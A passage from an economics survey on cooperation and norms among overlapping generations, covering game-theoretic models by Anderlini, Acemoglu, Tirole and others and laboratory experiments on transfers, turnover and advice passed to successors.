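| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −8, −5 |
| **War** | 1, −25 | −5, −8 | −10, −10 |

War is always worse for a country than defecting, which guarantees it at least −8. Yet if leaders care enough about the future, the two countries can be at war in all but one of every N periods, for any N. For example, with nine periods of war followed by one of cooperation, each country averages −8.8.

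A French leader who defects during a war immediately gains 2. But in each of the next few periods of peace, France will have to cooperate while Germany defects, so it will get −1 instead of 2. If the leader cares enough about the future, one such period outweighs the gain.

If French leaders knew that Germany was going to dominate the next peace, this threat would not deter them. They could defect in every war and accept −1 in every peace, for an average of −7.3, which is better than −8.8. The equilibrium works because leaders don't believe a message that France is due for punishment. A leader who receives one assumes that the predecessor made a mistake, expects a cooperative peace, and goes on fighting to protect it. The leader discovers the truth when the peace comes and Germany defects, but the next leader takes the same message for another mistake.

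As long as both countries follow the plan, nobody believes anything false. Leaders go to war because they foresee how their successors would misunderstand a refusal to fight. Unlike leaders in some other explanations of conflict, they know how terrible the war will be and don't misread the other side's intentions.

Anderlini and colleagues think such errors are plausible in groups that find it hard to accept blame. *Social Memory and Evidence from the Past* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2007), an earlier draft, quotes the historian William McNeill on the myth that traitors at home, not enemy armies, had defeated Germany in 1918. The parallel is loose because that myth spread after a real war, while the false memory in the model arises only if someone departs from the plan.

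In the model, a single wrong message can leave both countries defecting in every later peace, while each new leader is certain that this has never happened before.

### Why evidence may not help

The countries also have a public record of past actions, but it contains errors. Each entry is correct with probability (1 + 8γ)/9, where γ runs from 0 for a useless record to 1 for a perfect one. If γ is 0.9, about 91 percent of entries are correct. In the war equilibrium, which exists for every γ below 1, leaders ignore the record.

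Predecessors saw what happened, so their messages could in principle contain the whole truth, which an imperfect record never can. Anderlini and colleagues see a rough parallel with laboratory studies in which word of mouth preserves conventions, good or bad, more strongly than access to the historical record does.

But leaders in the model ignore the record only because they treat mistakes by other leaders as infinitely rare, while errors in the record are just uncommon. Suppose instead that a French leader initially puts the odds at a thousand to one against Germany having been dominating the peace. With γ at 0.9, an entry showing German domination is 82 times as likely when Germany dominated as when the countries cooperated. Two such entries would be enough to change the leader's mind.

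With a perfect record, the war equilibrium disappears. France's new leader can see everything that Germany's last leader saw and work out what message that leader sent. A private message from the French predecessor adds no information, so payoffs can't stay below −8 in the long run.

Giving leaders worse information about the present can have the same effect. Suppose they can no longer see what the other country is doing and must rely on the imperfect public record for current events too. A retiring leader then knows nothing useful about the other country that the successor can't find in the record. In any equilibrium where leaders don't randomize, private messages no longer affect payoffs, and neither country's long-run payoff can fall below −8.

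Between these cases, leaders may see current events imperfectly but more clearly than the later record shows. Messages can then matter again and produce payoffs that permanent players couldn't sustain. Anderlini and colleagues leave open whether those payoffs can still fall below −8 when leaders care almost as much about their successors as about themselves.

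## How norms persist and reverse as players are replaced

In the transfer game, a community can go on forever with everyone giving or with everyone keeping. The theorems don't explain why a community ends up with one custom or how it might later change to the other. For this reason, Acemoglu and Jackson, in *How cooperation evolves*, object to explaining different norms simply as different equilibria. The alternative is to study one equilibrium in which conduct changes over time as each cohort acts on its beliefs about its neighbours.

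### Reading the past through a norm

*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) studies a line of people who each live for two periods. Each person deals with their predecessor when young and their successor when old. They decide once, when young, whether to cooperate, and the decision applies to both dealings. Cooperating brings β if the partner cooperates and −α if the partner refuses, while refusing always brings 0. People therefore prefer to cooperate with a cooperative partner, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

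A person cooperates if

(1 − λ)P + λN ≥ α/(α + β).

P is the chance that the predecessor cooperated, N is the chance that the successor will reciprocate cooperation, and λ is the weight of the later dealing. The right-hand side is the confidence a person needs before taking the risk.

Newcomers see only a noisy signal of what their predecessor did. Some people are committed to one action whatever they see. A few people are *prominent*, meaning everyone who comes later knows exactly what they did.

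Suppose that 5 percent of people always cooperate, 5 percent always refuse, and both dealings matter equally. The clearest good signal is four times as likely after cooperation as after refusal, and the clearest bad signal is four times as likely after refusal as after cooperation. If the last prominent person cooperated and everyone has followed that example since, a newcomer starts out 95 percent sure that the predecessor cooperated, and the clearest bad signal lowers this only to 83 percent. If the last prominent person refused and everyone has followed that example, the newcomer starts out at 5 percent, and the clearest good signal raises this only to 17 percent.

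The result depends on how much confidence people need. This table describes the most cooperative equilibrium:

| Confidence needed | After prominent cooperation | After prominent refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.475 | All cooperate | All cooperate |
| 0.475 to 0.56 | All cooperate | All refuse at first, but some may cooperate later |
| 0.56 to 0.89 | All cooperate | All refuse |
| Above 0.89 | Cooperation fades or never starts | All refuse |

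(The table leaves out the committed people, who never change.)

In the third row, history alone determines what people do. An ordinary person who breaks the norm has no effect on anyone's later choices, because the successor dismisses the signal as noise. The norm lasts until a prominent person appears who is committed to the opposite action. If one person in fifty is prominent, this takes 1,000 generations on average.

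Acemoglu and Jackson apply the idea to a police force in which each officer works first with an older partner and then with a younger one. In a corrupt force, recruits dismiss modest signs of honesty in an older officer. Honest officers therefore can't expect honest partners, which gives them less reason to be honest.

Better information can weaken a good norm. If the clearest signals were a hundred times as likely after one action as after the other, the worst signal would cut a newcomer's confidence in cooperation from 95 to 16 percent. A newcomer who needs 70 percent confidence to cooperate would then refuse, but would still cooperate after the worst signal if signals were vaguer.

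When the required confidence is a little above 0.89, cooperation can start after a prominent example and then fade. The person who follows the example knows that their predecessor cooperated. The next person has to allow for the possibility that the person in between was committed to refusing, and the one after that also has to allow for someone having refused because of a bad signal. Each generation is therefore more suspicious than the last and expects more suspicion from its successors. Cooperation declines towards a steady level, which may be above zero. Arbitrary norms have also faded gradually in laboratory groups.

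Acemoglu and Jackson show that results similar to those for the coordination game hold in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from exploiting a cooperator is no larger than the loss from being exploited. Both are 1 in the version used here, so it just meets this condition. Signals must also be precise enough, and dealings with successors important enough, for people to care how those successors will respond.

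### What a prominent person can do

A prominent person can end a norm of refusal without being committed to cooperation. Suppose people need a confidence of at least 0.55 to cooperate, where confidence is the average of the chance that their predecessor cooperated and the share of successors they expect to cooperate. Suppose also that a favourable signal suggests a 15 percent chance that the predecessor cooperated. An ordinary person who cooperates can expect only about 5 percent of successors to do the same, so their confidence is about 0.10. A prominent person can expect 95 percent of successors to follow, so their confidence is exactly 0.55.

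If people need a confidence of 0.7, nobody would break the norm out of self-interest, because even the best signal gives a prominent person a confidence of only 0.56. In this example, someone who comes directly after a prominent refuser can't break it out of self-interest either, because they know that their predecessor refused.

It also matters that everyone sees the example. If only the immediate successor saw it clearly, that player would worry that the next generation, not knowing about it, might misread the successor's cooperation. Even an act that the successor doesn't see clearly can help change a norm if later generations will all know about it.

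Acemoglu and Jackson interpret Nelson Mandela's conduct after South Africa's first multiracial elections this way. In 1995 Mandela presented the World Cup to the national rugby team while wearing its jersey, long a symbol of apartheid. They also mention George Washington's refusal to be considered for a third term. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since a famous gesture may reflect a change already under way.

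Acemoglu and Jackson also cite statistical evidence from Borowiecki, who found that Italian provinces where more prominent composers were born during the Renaissance provide more cultural goods today. A one-standard-deviation increase in composer births is associated with a 0.4-standard-deviation increase in current provision. This is consistent with prominent people having a lasting effect, but Acemoglu and Jackson acknowledge other possible explanations.

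### Conflicts that begin by mistake

A single misunderstanding has no further effect under a firmly established norm, but it can start a long conflict between groups that are unsure of each other's intentions. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that take turns to act, each time through a new representative. The representative responds to the other group's last act and then makes a new approach, which the other group's next representative sees. Both the response and the approach can be peaceful or hostile.

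Each group is either normal or permanently hostile. A normal group wants peace if the other group is peaceful. The representatives see only how the last approach looked, and a peaceful approach sometimes looks hostile. A hostile approach never looks peaceful, so an approach that looks peaceful proves that the other group is normal.

If an approach looks hostile, the representative has to judge whether the other group is really hostile or whether a mistake has set off a chain of retaliation. Let μ be the initial probability that the other group is hostile and e the probability that a peaceful approach looks hostile. After t opportunities for a mistake, someone who sees hostility believes that the other group is truly hostile with probability

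μ / [μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − e)ᵗ)].

This falls as t rises, because the chance that two normal groups have stumbled into a conflict keeps growing.

Suppose μ is 20 percent and e is 5 percent. Peace is worth 1 to a normal group, mutual hostility is worth 0, and a peaceful approach that meets with hostility costs 1. A representative will then risk a peaceful approach if the other group is hostile with a probability of at most 47 percent. These are the beliefs of representatives who see hostility:

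| Opportunities for a mistake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the other group is hostile | 83% | 72% | 64% | 57% | 52% | 49% | 45% |

The first six retaliate and make hostile approaches of their own. The seventh also retaliates, but then makes a peaceful approach because hostility is by then such weak evidence about the other group. If the other group is normal and sees the approach correctly, peace returns and the count starts again. A mistake therefore leads to between one and seven hostile-looking approaches, depending on when in the cycle it happens.

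Conflict spreads because nobody knows how it began. If a group learned that the other side was retaliating only because it had misread one of the group's peaceful acts, the group would know that the retaliation was no sign of bad intentions and would make peace at once. In the war between dynasties described earlier, by contrast, the fighting continues because each leader disbelieves the predecessor's message.

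Making mistakes rarer doesn't get rid of conflict, as these figures for two normal groups show:

| Chance of misreading a peaceful approach | Longest conflict, in approaches | Share of approaches that look hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 18% |
| 1% | 30 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 289 | 13% |

When mistakes are very rare, apparent hostility is strong evidence of real hostility, so groups take much longer to try peace again. Conflict becomes negligible only if the initial suspicion also approaches zero.

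The fixed schedule is unrealistic because it requires everyone to know how many opportunities there have been. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider representatives who don't know the date. With the numbers above, a representative who sees hostility approaches peacefully with a probability of about 14 percent. Peace also keeps returning if representatives remember any fixed number of past signals, but no longer at regular intervals.

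Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Northern Ireland and Colombia. In Northern Ireland, a ceasefire in 1994 led to the Good Friday Agreement in 1998. In Colombia, Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 to 1902 and again after 1948, until they agreed to share power in 1957. The political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn attributes the Colombian peace partly to political learning and partly to both sides' horror at the violence, which would be a different mechanism.

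There is more direct evidence for how conflicts spread. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that Croats who received nationalistic Serbian radio broadcasts were more nationalistic and more supportive of anti-Serbian actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say serious empirical work is still needed to test whether their mechanism explains how conflicts end.

### Inheriting a bad name

A group's bad reputation can also outlast everyone who earned it. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) studies this with a model of corruption in which people deal with a new client each period. Clients offer valuable work only to people they trust, and give everyone else less valuable work, where cheating does less damage.

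Some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating against the risk to their reputation. In the simplest version of the model, if a person has ever cheated, a client finds out with probability x, no matter how many times the person did it. So an opportunist who has cheated once has no reason to stop. Clients can't tell newcomers from people who have been around for years.

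Suppose 40 percent of people are always honest, 10 percent always cheat and 50 percent are opportunists. In each period, newcomers replace the 5 percent who leave. Clients discover a person's past cheating half the time, and they need to be 80 percent sure of honest treatment before offering valuable work. A person with no known offence has a 94 percent chance of being honest if opportunists are honest, which is enough for clients to trust them, but a 56 percent chance if opportunists cheat, which is not enough.

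Both the honest and the corrupt community can last. Suppose cheating brings an extra 1 per period, valuable work is worth 4 more than the alternative, and the discount factor δ, which allows for the chance of leaving, is 0.9. In the honest community, an opportunist who cheats loses an average of 2 per period from the next period on. Discounted by one period, that loss is worth 1.8, which is more than the gain of 1, so opportunists stay honest. In the corrupt community, opportunists cheat because a clean record brings no trust.

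Now suppose that the honest community has one period in which every opportunist cheats, perhaps because the temptation is unusually large. Even if the temptation then disappears and all newcomers are honest, enough of the old offenders remain undetected to keep clients suspicious for 15 periods.

A newcomer has to decide whether to stay honest that long. Cheating brings G more in every period, and its cost begins only once trust has returned, after T periods. If W is the extra value of trusted work, a newcomer cheats when

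G > xδᵀW.

With T = 15, the right-hand side is 0.41, well below 1, so newcomers cheat. The next cohort finds just as many tainted people as before and makes the same choice, and so does every cohort after it. (Tirole's own condition for the trap is a little stricter, and the example meets it as well.)

Newcomers would stay honest if suspicion lasted at most six periods, so the trap is avoidable. If clients discovered past cheating 70 percent of the time instead of 50, a clean record would be more convincing, and suspicion would last only seven periods. The right-hand side would then rise to 1.34, enough to keep newcomers honest. The trap would also disappear in this example if clients could see when each person arrived, because they would know that newcomers took no part in the bad period.

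A short crackdown does not work, because once it ends, new entrants still face a long wait for trust and go back to cheating. In the example, a crackdown must keep opportunists honest for nine periods before staying honest is worthwhile without it. Even then, the norm recovers only if clients expect it to.

Faster turnover would end suspicion sooner. If 20 percent of players left in each period instead of 5 percent, it would last only three periods. But newcomers would still cheat, because with shorter careers they would care less about future trust.

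A firm that has lost its reputation for quality can recover it by dismissing its whole workforce at once, which a country or an ethnic group cannot do. Tirole shows that this may be the firm's only way to recover, even though it means firing honest workers too. Replacing everyone may still be too expensive for the firm.

Tirole uses the model to explain why corruption persists in some countries and not in others, without attributing it to national character. The model also suggests that corruption rises more easily than it falls, but Tirole presents this as an example, not a general result.

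### Marks that the next partner sees

A clean record is more informative if every offence is recorded. *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, October 2025) studies such records in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player meets one older partner when young and one younger partner when old. Anyone who defects against a cooperator when young receives a mark that the next partner sees.

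Honest players cooperate unless their partner has a mark on their record. The others are strategic and always defect when old, so when young they cooperate only to keep a clean record they can exploit later. They differ in how much they lose if they cooperate with a defector.

The mark works even though it contains only one fact about the past. In the transfer game, players with equally short records had no strict reason to punish anyone. Here, a marked partner must be a strategic player who is about to defect, so the best response is to defect too.

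The October paper concluded that more honest players can mean less cooperation when the gain from defection is large. A later revision, *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), corrects the calculation and changes the interpretation. The first version had treated an unmarked older partner as no more likely to be honest than anyone else. But some strategic players acquire marks and honest players never do, so an unmarked older partner is more likely to be honest. If 60 percent of players are honest and all young strategic players defect, the probability is 79 percent.

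Suppose that mutual cooperation brings 1 and defecting against a cooperator brings 3. If 60 percent of players are honest, there are two stable outcomes, one in which all young strategic players cooperate with clean partners and one in which none do. Between them lies a tipping point:

| Honest players | Tipping point: share of young strategic players who cooperate | Young players' cooperation with clean partners at that point |
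|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 75% |
| 60% | 24% | 70% |
| 65% | 6% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the last column falls as honesty rises. But a community would not stay at the tipping point, because players move towards full cooperation if they expect slightly more cooperation than that, and towards none if they expect slightly less. More honesty lowers the tipping point, which makes full cooperation easier to reach. When the gain from defection is moderate, there is only one equilibrium, and adding honest players doesn't reduce cooperation in it.

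The other main finding of the October paper, that clearing marks at random doesn't help, holds up better. Clearing marks reduces the penalty for defection and makes a clean record less informative. In the revised model, it lowers cooperation in any stable equilibrium where only some strategic players cooperate, and it raises the tipping point. With 60 percent honest players and the payoffs above, randomly clearing more than one mark in nine leaves only one equilibrium, in which all strategic players defect.

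This doesn't rule out forgiveness in general. In the model, every mark is deserved and matters for only one more meeting, so clearing it can't correct a false accusation or give a reformed offender another chance. A system that makes mistakes might benefit from clearing some marks.

### How long one shock lasts

The four models give very different answers for a single bad event:

| Model | Event | How long it affects others |
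|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Jackson | An ordinary person refuses under a firm cooperative norm | Only that person's two partners |
| Acemoglu and Jackson | A prominent person refuses, and the norm changes | Until a prominent person reverses it |
| Acemoglu and Wolitzky | A group misreads one peaceful act | Until a representative tries peace again |
| Tirole | All opportunists cheat for one period | Forever, if newcomers won't wait for trust |
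| Li and Lukyanov | All young strategic players defect for one period | One more period, if expectations stay the same |

Similar waves of defection have different effects in the last two models, depending on whether offenders are identified. In Tirole's model, many offenders go undetected, so clients distrust everyone with a clean record, including newcomers. Newcomers then cheat and become the next cohort's undetected offenders. In Li and Lukyanov's model, every young player who exploited a cooperator has a mark, so a wave of defections makes the remaining clean players more trustworthy. The next cohort can cooperate with the clean players and refuse the marked ones, who then leave. But the wave can end cooperation for good if it lowers expected cooperation below the tipping point.

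A shock lasts longer when newcomers respond to it in a way that looks like the original offence. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, newcomers retaliate, but as the chances for a mistake accumulate, hostility becomes weaker evidence that the other side is inherently hostile, and eventually someone tries peace. In Tirole's model, newcomers respond to suspicion by cheating, so the suspicion stays accurate and clients have no similar reason to reconsider.

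More information therefore helps in some of these communities and not in others. Better records of individuals can free Tirole's newcomers from their elders' reputation, and a conflict between normal groups would end immediately if they knew who started it. But under a cooperative norm like Acemoglu and Jackson's, people keep cooperating partly because they can dismiss a bad signal as noise, and clearer signals would make them respond to every lapse.

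## Laboratory tests of cooperation with overlapping players

Offerman and colleagues had 77 people at Tilburg University play the transfer game for Dutch guilders to find out which equilibrium they would reach, universal giving or universal keeping. A computer placed the participants in lines. Before the live game, each participant also wrote a full strategy, stating what they would do at any place in the line and after any history. A die roll determined whether the strategy or the live choice counted for payment.

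Of the 77 participants, 39 received only the rules. They made 31 choices and gave 5 times, or 16.1 percent of the time. No gift led to another, so the givers got 15 guilders each, while those who did not give averaged about 37.

In their written strategies, 71.8 percent of the 39 people in this group planned to keep rather than give, no matter what had happened before, and only two described anything like a trigger strategy. At most 28 percent of successors might have rewarded a gift, but giving is worthwhile only if at least 43 percent do. A selfish player who correctly guessed what the others would do therefore had good reason to keep.

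### Advice to use the grim rule

The other 38 participants also heard advice from someone who had taken part in an earlier session. The adviser recommended the grim rule and explained that following it was in each player's interest if everyone else followed it too.

With this advice, participants gave in 11 of 30 choices (36.7 percent). The increase is only marginally significant (p = 0.06). People in the same line influence one another, so the test compares whole lines, and each treatment had just four.

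The advice had a clearer effect on the written strategies:

| Strategy | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 71.8% | 42.1% |
| Always give | 12.8% | 5.3% |
| The recommended grim rule | – | 21.1% |
| Another trigger strategy | 5.1% | 31.6% |
| Other | 10.3% | 0% |

By this count, 20 of the 38 people who heard the advice made their choice depend on the past. But in the version of the paper published in 2001, Offerman and colleagues wrote that most participants still used "safe history-independent strategies". Reclassifying two people would reverse the majority in this count.

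Offerman and colleagues then simulated how the strategies would work together. They put all the strategies from one treatment in a random order, worked out the resulting choices, and repeated this a million times. Without the advice, about 18 percent of choices were gifts at every place in the line. With it, the share started at 37 percent but soon fell to 7 percent, so the advice eventually reduced giving.

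This is because grim players stop giving as soon as anyone has kept, and 16 of the 38 strategies always kept. There is only an 18 percent chance that none of the first three players uses one of these 16 strategies, and a 5 percent chance that none of the first five does. Many of the participants' own trigger strategies also began by keeping, as a precaution. Once someone in a line had kept, almost the only players still giving were those who always gave, and there were fewer of them than in the group without advice.

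Offerman and colleagues reran the simulation with tit-for-tat in place of the grim rule, and giving still fell to 9 percent. Tit-for-tat lets giving resume, but after one player keeps, each tit-for-tat player who follows also keeps until someone gives unconditionally, and few players did so. If 42 percent of players always kept, 5 percent always gave and the rest copied their predecessor, the share of gifts would settle at 5/(5 + 42), or about 11 percent.

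The defector-detector rule, which doesn't treat keeping as an offence when it is justified, raised the average to 23 percent. But its users earned slightly less than people who always kept, and their earnings varied more, so Offerman and colleagues would not have advised an individual to use it.

Participants were more lenient in live play than in their written strategies. Five of the 11 gifts in the advice treatment came from participants who had written down the grim rule and then gave when it required them to keep. Offerman and colleagues suspect that some people noticed how harsh the rule was only when they had to apply it.

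This leniency kept some lines going, but it also made keeping more profitable than giving. Successors gave to 60 percent of those who had given and to 29 percent of those who had kept, so givers averaged 36 guilders and keepers 42.50. If successors had punished every keep, keepers would have received 30, less than givers did. The defector-detector rule is meant to avoid both problems, but only two of the 77 participants devised a version of it.

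Practice might help players cooperate. Offerman and colleagues cite an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which people who played many repeated games of fixed length gradually learned something like a trigger strategy. But they doubt that such learning applies to pensions, because people who find out in old age whether their children will support them can't go back and treat their own parents differently.

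### Giving without an incentive

Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1998), in *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment*, studied a pension game with a fixed end. Backward induction rules out transfers between selfish players in such a game, but participants made substantial ones.

These transfers don't seem to have depended much on the threat of punishment. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995), an earlier discussion paper, reports that the level of transfers depended little on whether later players could see what earlier ones gave (monitoring). It also reports only weak signs that people rewarded generosity towards an earlier generation. Even experienced players kept making fairly high transfers.

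In Hammond's equilibrium, by contrast, people give only because their successors will know about it. If transfers hardly change when successors can't see them, generosity or a wish to raise the group's total earnings is a more likely motive. Trigger strategies would then add little, at least in this game.

In *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings*, van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1997) found that participants gradually opted out of transfers to the old when they could also save for their own old age.

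### Replacing members one at a time

Xu and Potters compared staggered with simultaneous replacement of members in two-person organizations. When membership overlapped, incoming members responded to the organization's history, as Cremer's cooperative equilibrium requires. But this did not raise cooperation substantially, so Xu and Potters call the support for the theory weak at best.

Newcomers can use the record and still cooperate very little. A newcomer who cooperates only after a good history will defect after a bad one, so cooperation tends to stay low in an organization that starts badly. Conditional players followed the same pattern in Offerman and colleagues' simulations.

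Staggering had a clearer benefit, though through a different mechanism, in the experiment reported in *Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015). The 152 participants played in groups of four. In each period, every member divided 100 tokens between a private account, which paid its owner 10 cents per token, and a public account, which paid each of the four members 4 cents per token. Each member would earn $16 if everyone contributed all their tokens and $10 if nobody contributed.

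Eight groups kept the same members for 12 periods. Another eight ran for 36 periods and replaced one member every three periods, so most people still played for 12. Participants learned on entering how long they would stay, but nothing about earlier contributions. Selfish players should contribute nothing in either treatment.

| Average contribution, as a share of tokens | Fixed groups | Staggered groups |
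|---|---|---|
| All periods | 22.5% | 26.5% |
| Period 12 | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| Last period of a 12-period career | 4.9% | 16.2% |
| Last period of the whole group | 4.9% | 11.5% |

Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group, but the staggered groups lasted three times as long. Contributions fell by about 3 percentage points with each period of a person's career in fixed groups, compared with 1.5 points in staggered groups. Members of staggered groups also gave more than three times as much in their last period as members of fixed groups did, even though they then left the room and could receive nothing in return. In period 36, when the game ended for all four members of a staggered group at once, this difference was no longer significant.

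These departing members weren't contributing to earn a terminal bonus, since no later period remained in which anyone could give them one. Duffy and Lafky think they may have been reciprocating the generosity of newcomers, who kept arriving expecting the group to contribute about half its tokens. A newcomer's arrival didn't immediately make the others more generous, but members did respond to what the rest of the group had contributed in the previous two periods. They may also have given more because they knew their colleagues were not about to leave.

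Newcomers' ignorance of past contributions may have helped cooperation in this experiment, although it is an obstacle in the theory, because the record would often have shown them that contributions were falling. Duffy and Lafky withheld the record so that newcomers in both treatments would start with the same information. They did not test what would happen if newcomers could see it.

Turnover can also harm a group's performance. McCarter and Sheremeta (2013), in *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, had groups of four play a coordination game and replaced two members halfway through. Trust fell after the newcomers arrived, and the groups performed worse as a result. Telling the existing members about the newcomers' past performance reduced the damage, but only if the newcomers also knew the existing members' history.

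*Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 1.5 million decisions by 135,000 players of an online game. The groups changed membership about 234,000 times, and these changes were associated with less cooperation. The data are observational, so some players may have left because their group was already cooperating poorly.

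Newcomers may adapt to a group more than they change it. In *Cooperation in changing groups*, a thesis based on laboratory, online and field research, Otten (2023) found that newcomers at first contribute differently from existing members but largely conform over time. Existing members punish newcomers more than one another for breaking norms, and newcomers have less influence on what the group provides. This fits the idea that a norm can outlast the people who started it, but also means generous newcomers may be unable to make an uncooperative group cooperate.

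### Doubts about successors

People may neglect later players because they are selfish or because they doubt that their successors will continue what they have begun. Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues separated these two explanations in an experiment with 162 people, reported in *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments* (2015).

Groups of three played a game modelled on greenhouse gas emissions. In each round, each member chose from 1 to 11 tokens. Choosing 7 brought the highest immediate payoff, 937 points, while choosing 4 brought 703. But the more tokens the group used, the lower everyone's payoffs were in the next round. If all three members always chose 7, the most anyone could earn fell to 453 points in the second round and 252 in the fifth. If they always chose 4, each could keep earning 703. After every round, there was a three-quarters chance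 that the game would continue.

In one treatment, the same three people played every round. In the other two, new people took over each round, and the experimenters paid them either for their own round alone or for that round plus everything their successors in the same role earned later. The second payment scheme uses money to create dynastic preferences, so in theory these players can reach the same cooperative equilibrium as permanent players.

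| Players | Paid for | Number of chains | Average tokens used by a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people throughout | All rounds | 6 | 13.6 |
| New people each round | Own round and later ones | 5 | 15.3 |
| New people each round | Own round only | 4 | 18.0 |

A total of 12 tokens is best for all rounds together, and players who care only about their own round should use 21. There is also an equilibrium with 18 tokens, in which players care about the future but don't reward or punish past behaviour.

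Participants paid only for their own round used fewer tokens than selfish players would, so some of them accepted lower earnings to benefit strangers who would play later. Sherstyuk and colleagues attribute this restraint partly to having made participants aware of the harm they could pass on to later players. These groups still used significantly more tokens than permanent players did.

The comparison between permanent players and those paid for their successors' results is more revealing, because both had a financial reason to look ahead. Sherstyuk and colleagues estimated that permanent groups were moving towards 12 tokens, the best possible total, and successive groups towards 15.9. They attribute the gap to uncertainty about what later players would do. If Ann expects her successors to use too many tokens anyway, she loses points now by holding back and may do less good than she hoped.

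The difference between the two overall averages is not statistically significant, and the chains of successive groups varied a lot. Two of the five chains averaged 10.7 and 13.0 tokens, while the other three averaged around 17.5. Some chains apparently settled near the cooperative equilibrium and others near the uncooperative one, even though players in every chain had the same incentives and could read the history and advice left by earlier players.

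Permanent players are also uncertain about what the other players will do. Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation falls as groups get larger, even when the condition for a cooperative equilibrium stays the same. They attribute the decline to this *strategic uncertainty*.

One measure of how much this uncertainty matters is the range of beliefs for which defection is the better choice. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) used such measures to make predictions for an experiment with 520 participants, who each played 20 repeated games. One model, based on earlier experiments, predicted that shrinking the range from 33 percent to 4 percent would raise first-round cooperation by 35 percentage points. In the transfer game, the corresponding range is 43 percent if every successor either follows the grim rule or always keeps.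 The comparison is rough because the games are so different, but it suggests that a cooperative equilibrium can exist and still be hard to reach.

### Random stopping in place of an endless game

Offerman and colleagues and Sherstyuk and colleagues both used random stopping to simulate an endless game. In the transfer game, however, participants could work out that the line had to end. One session had 23 people in the room. With a 90 percent chance of continuing after each choice, about one line in ten should have more than 22 choices, which is too many for a group that size. The experimenters had drawn the lengths in advance, invited more people than they needed and run two lines at once, so participants couldn't guess the exact length. But Kavka's argument applies whenever there is a commonly known upper limit, and the number of people in the room provides one.

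Few participants probably reasoned this way. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who had received no advice agreed most with the statement that it is always best to keep, whatever earlier players did. Those who had received advice agreed most that their own choice would affect their successor's. The participants without advice seem to have overlooked the link between one player's choice and the next, which is a simpler mistake than miscalculating the end of the game.

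The permanent players in Sherstyuk and colleagues' experiment are further evidence that random stopping doesn't by itself prevent cooperation. They came close to the best possible outcome even though their game had a one-in-four chance of ending after each round, compared with one in ten in the transfer game. The two games differ in other ways, but Sherstyuk and colleagues used the same stopping rule for permanent and successive players, so it can't explain why the successive players were less restrained.

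## Laboratory tests of advice passed to successors

A group can keep a mistaken norm after everyone who started it has left. In 1961, the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell had small groups estimate how far a still point of light in a dark room seemed to move. At first most members were accomplices who announced exaggerated estimates, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then gradually replaced the accomplices, and later the earliest participants, with new participants. Estimates stayed too high for several replacements after the last accomplice had left, but eventually returned to normal.

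It isn't surprising that the norm faded, since nobody gained by exaggerating and every newcomer could look at the light. A custom might last longer if people have a reason to follow it and those who leave can explain it to their successors.

### Playing for a successor one never meets

In *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, Schotter and Sopher (2000; an early version of a 2003 article) tested advice to successors with a design that later experiments adopted. One generation plays a game and leaves, and each player writes advice for the person who takes over the same role. Players receive their own earnings plus half of their successor's, which gives them a reason to write useful advice.

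Unlike the players in Cremer's, Salant's and Kandori's models, these generations never play together. A successor can't reward or punish a predecessor, so the design can't test whether terminal bonuses keep departing members cooperating. The design is closer to the dynasties discussed earlier, except that players care about only one later generation, and half as much as they care about themselves.

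The game resembles Olga and Paul's choice between a concert and a football match. If both players choose 1, the row player gets 150 francs (worth $6) and the column player gets 50. If both choose 2, these payoffs are swapped. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Each pair played once. Before choosing, each player read a suggested choice and a message from their predecessor, and estimated how likely their opponent was to make each choice.

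The main line ran for 81 generations, and its players received advice and a full record of past choices. After generation 52, Schotter and Sopher started two branches from the same history. In one, newcomers received advice but saw only the previous generation's result. In the other, they saw the full record but received no advice.

| What newcomers received | Generations | Generations that coordinated | Share |
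|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and the full record | 81 | 47 | 58% |
| Advice and the last result | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| The full record only | 66 | 19 | 29% |

Advice therefore seems to have helped much more than the record did. However, two people who each tossed a fair coin would coordinate half the time, so 49 percent is not impressive. People did strikingly badly with only the record, mostly because each side held out for its own favourite outcome.

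The comparison with the main line also slightly overstates the effect of advice. The branches began during a period of poor coordination, and from generation 46 onwards the main line coordinated only 44 percent of the time. This is still well above 29 percent, but there was only one line of each kind, and the generations within a line influenced one another.

### Why conventions broke down

The main line went through four phases:

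| Generations | Both chose 1 (better for row) | Both chose 2 (better for column) | Failed to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 2 | 17 | 5 |
| 25–45 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 46–66 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 67–81 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

The first convention included a run of nine generations, then almost disappeared for 42. Row players had no financial reason to break it. A row player who followed the convention got 50 plus half of the successor's 50, for a total of 75. A row player who broke it got 0 plus half of the successor's payoff, which came to 75 even if the convention switched at once and the successor got 150.

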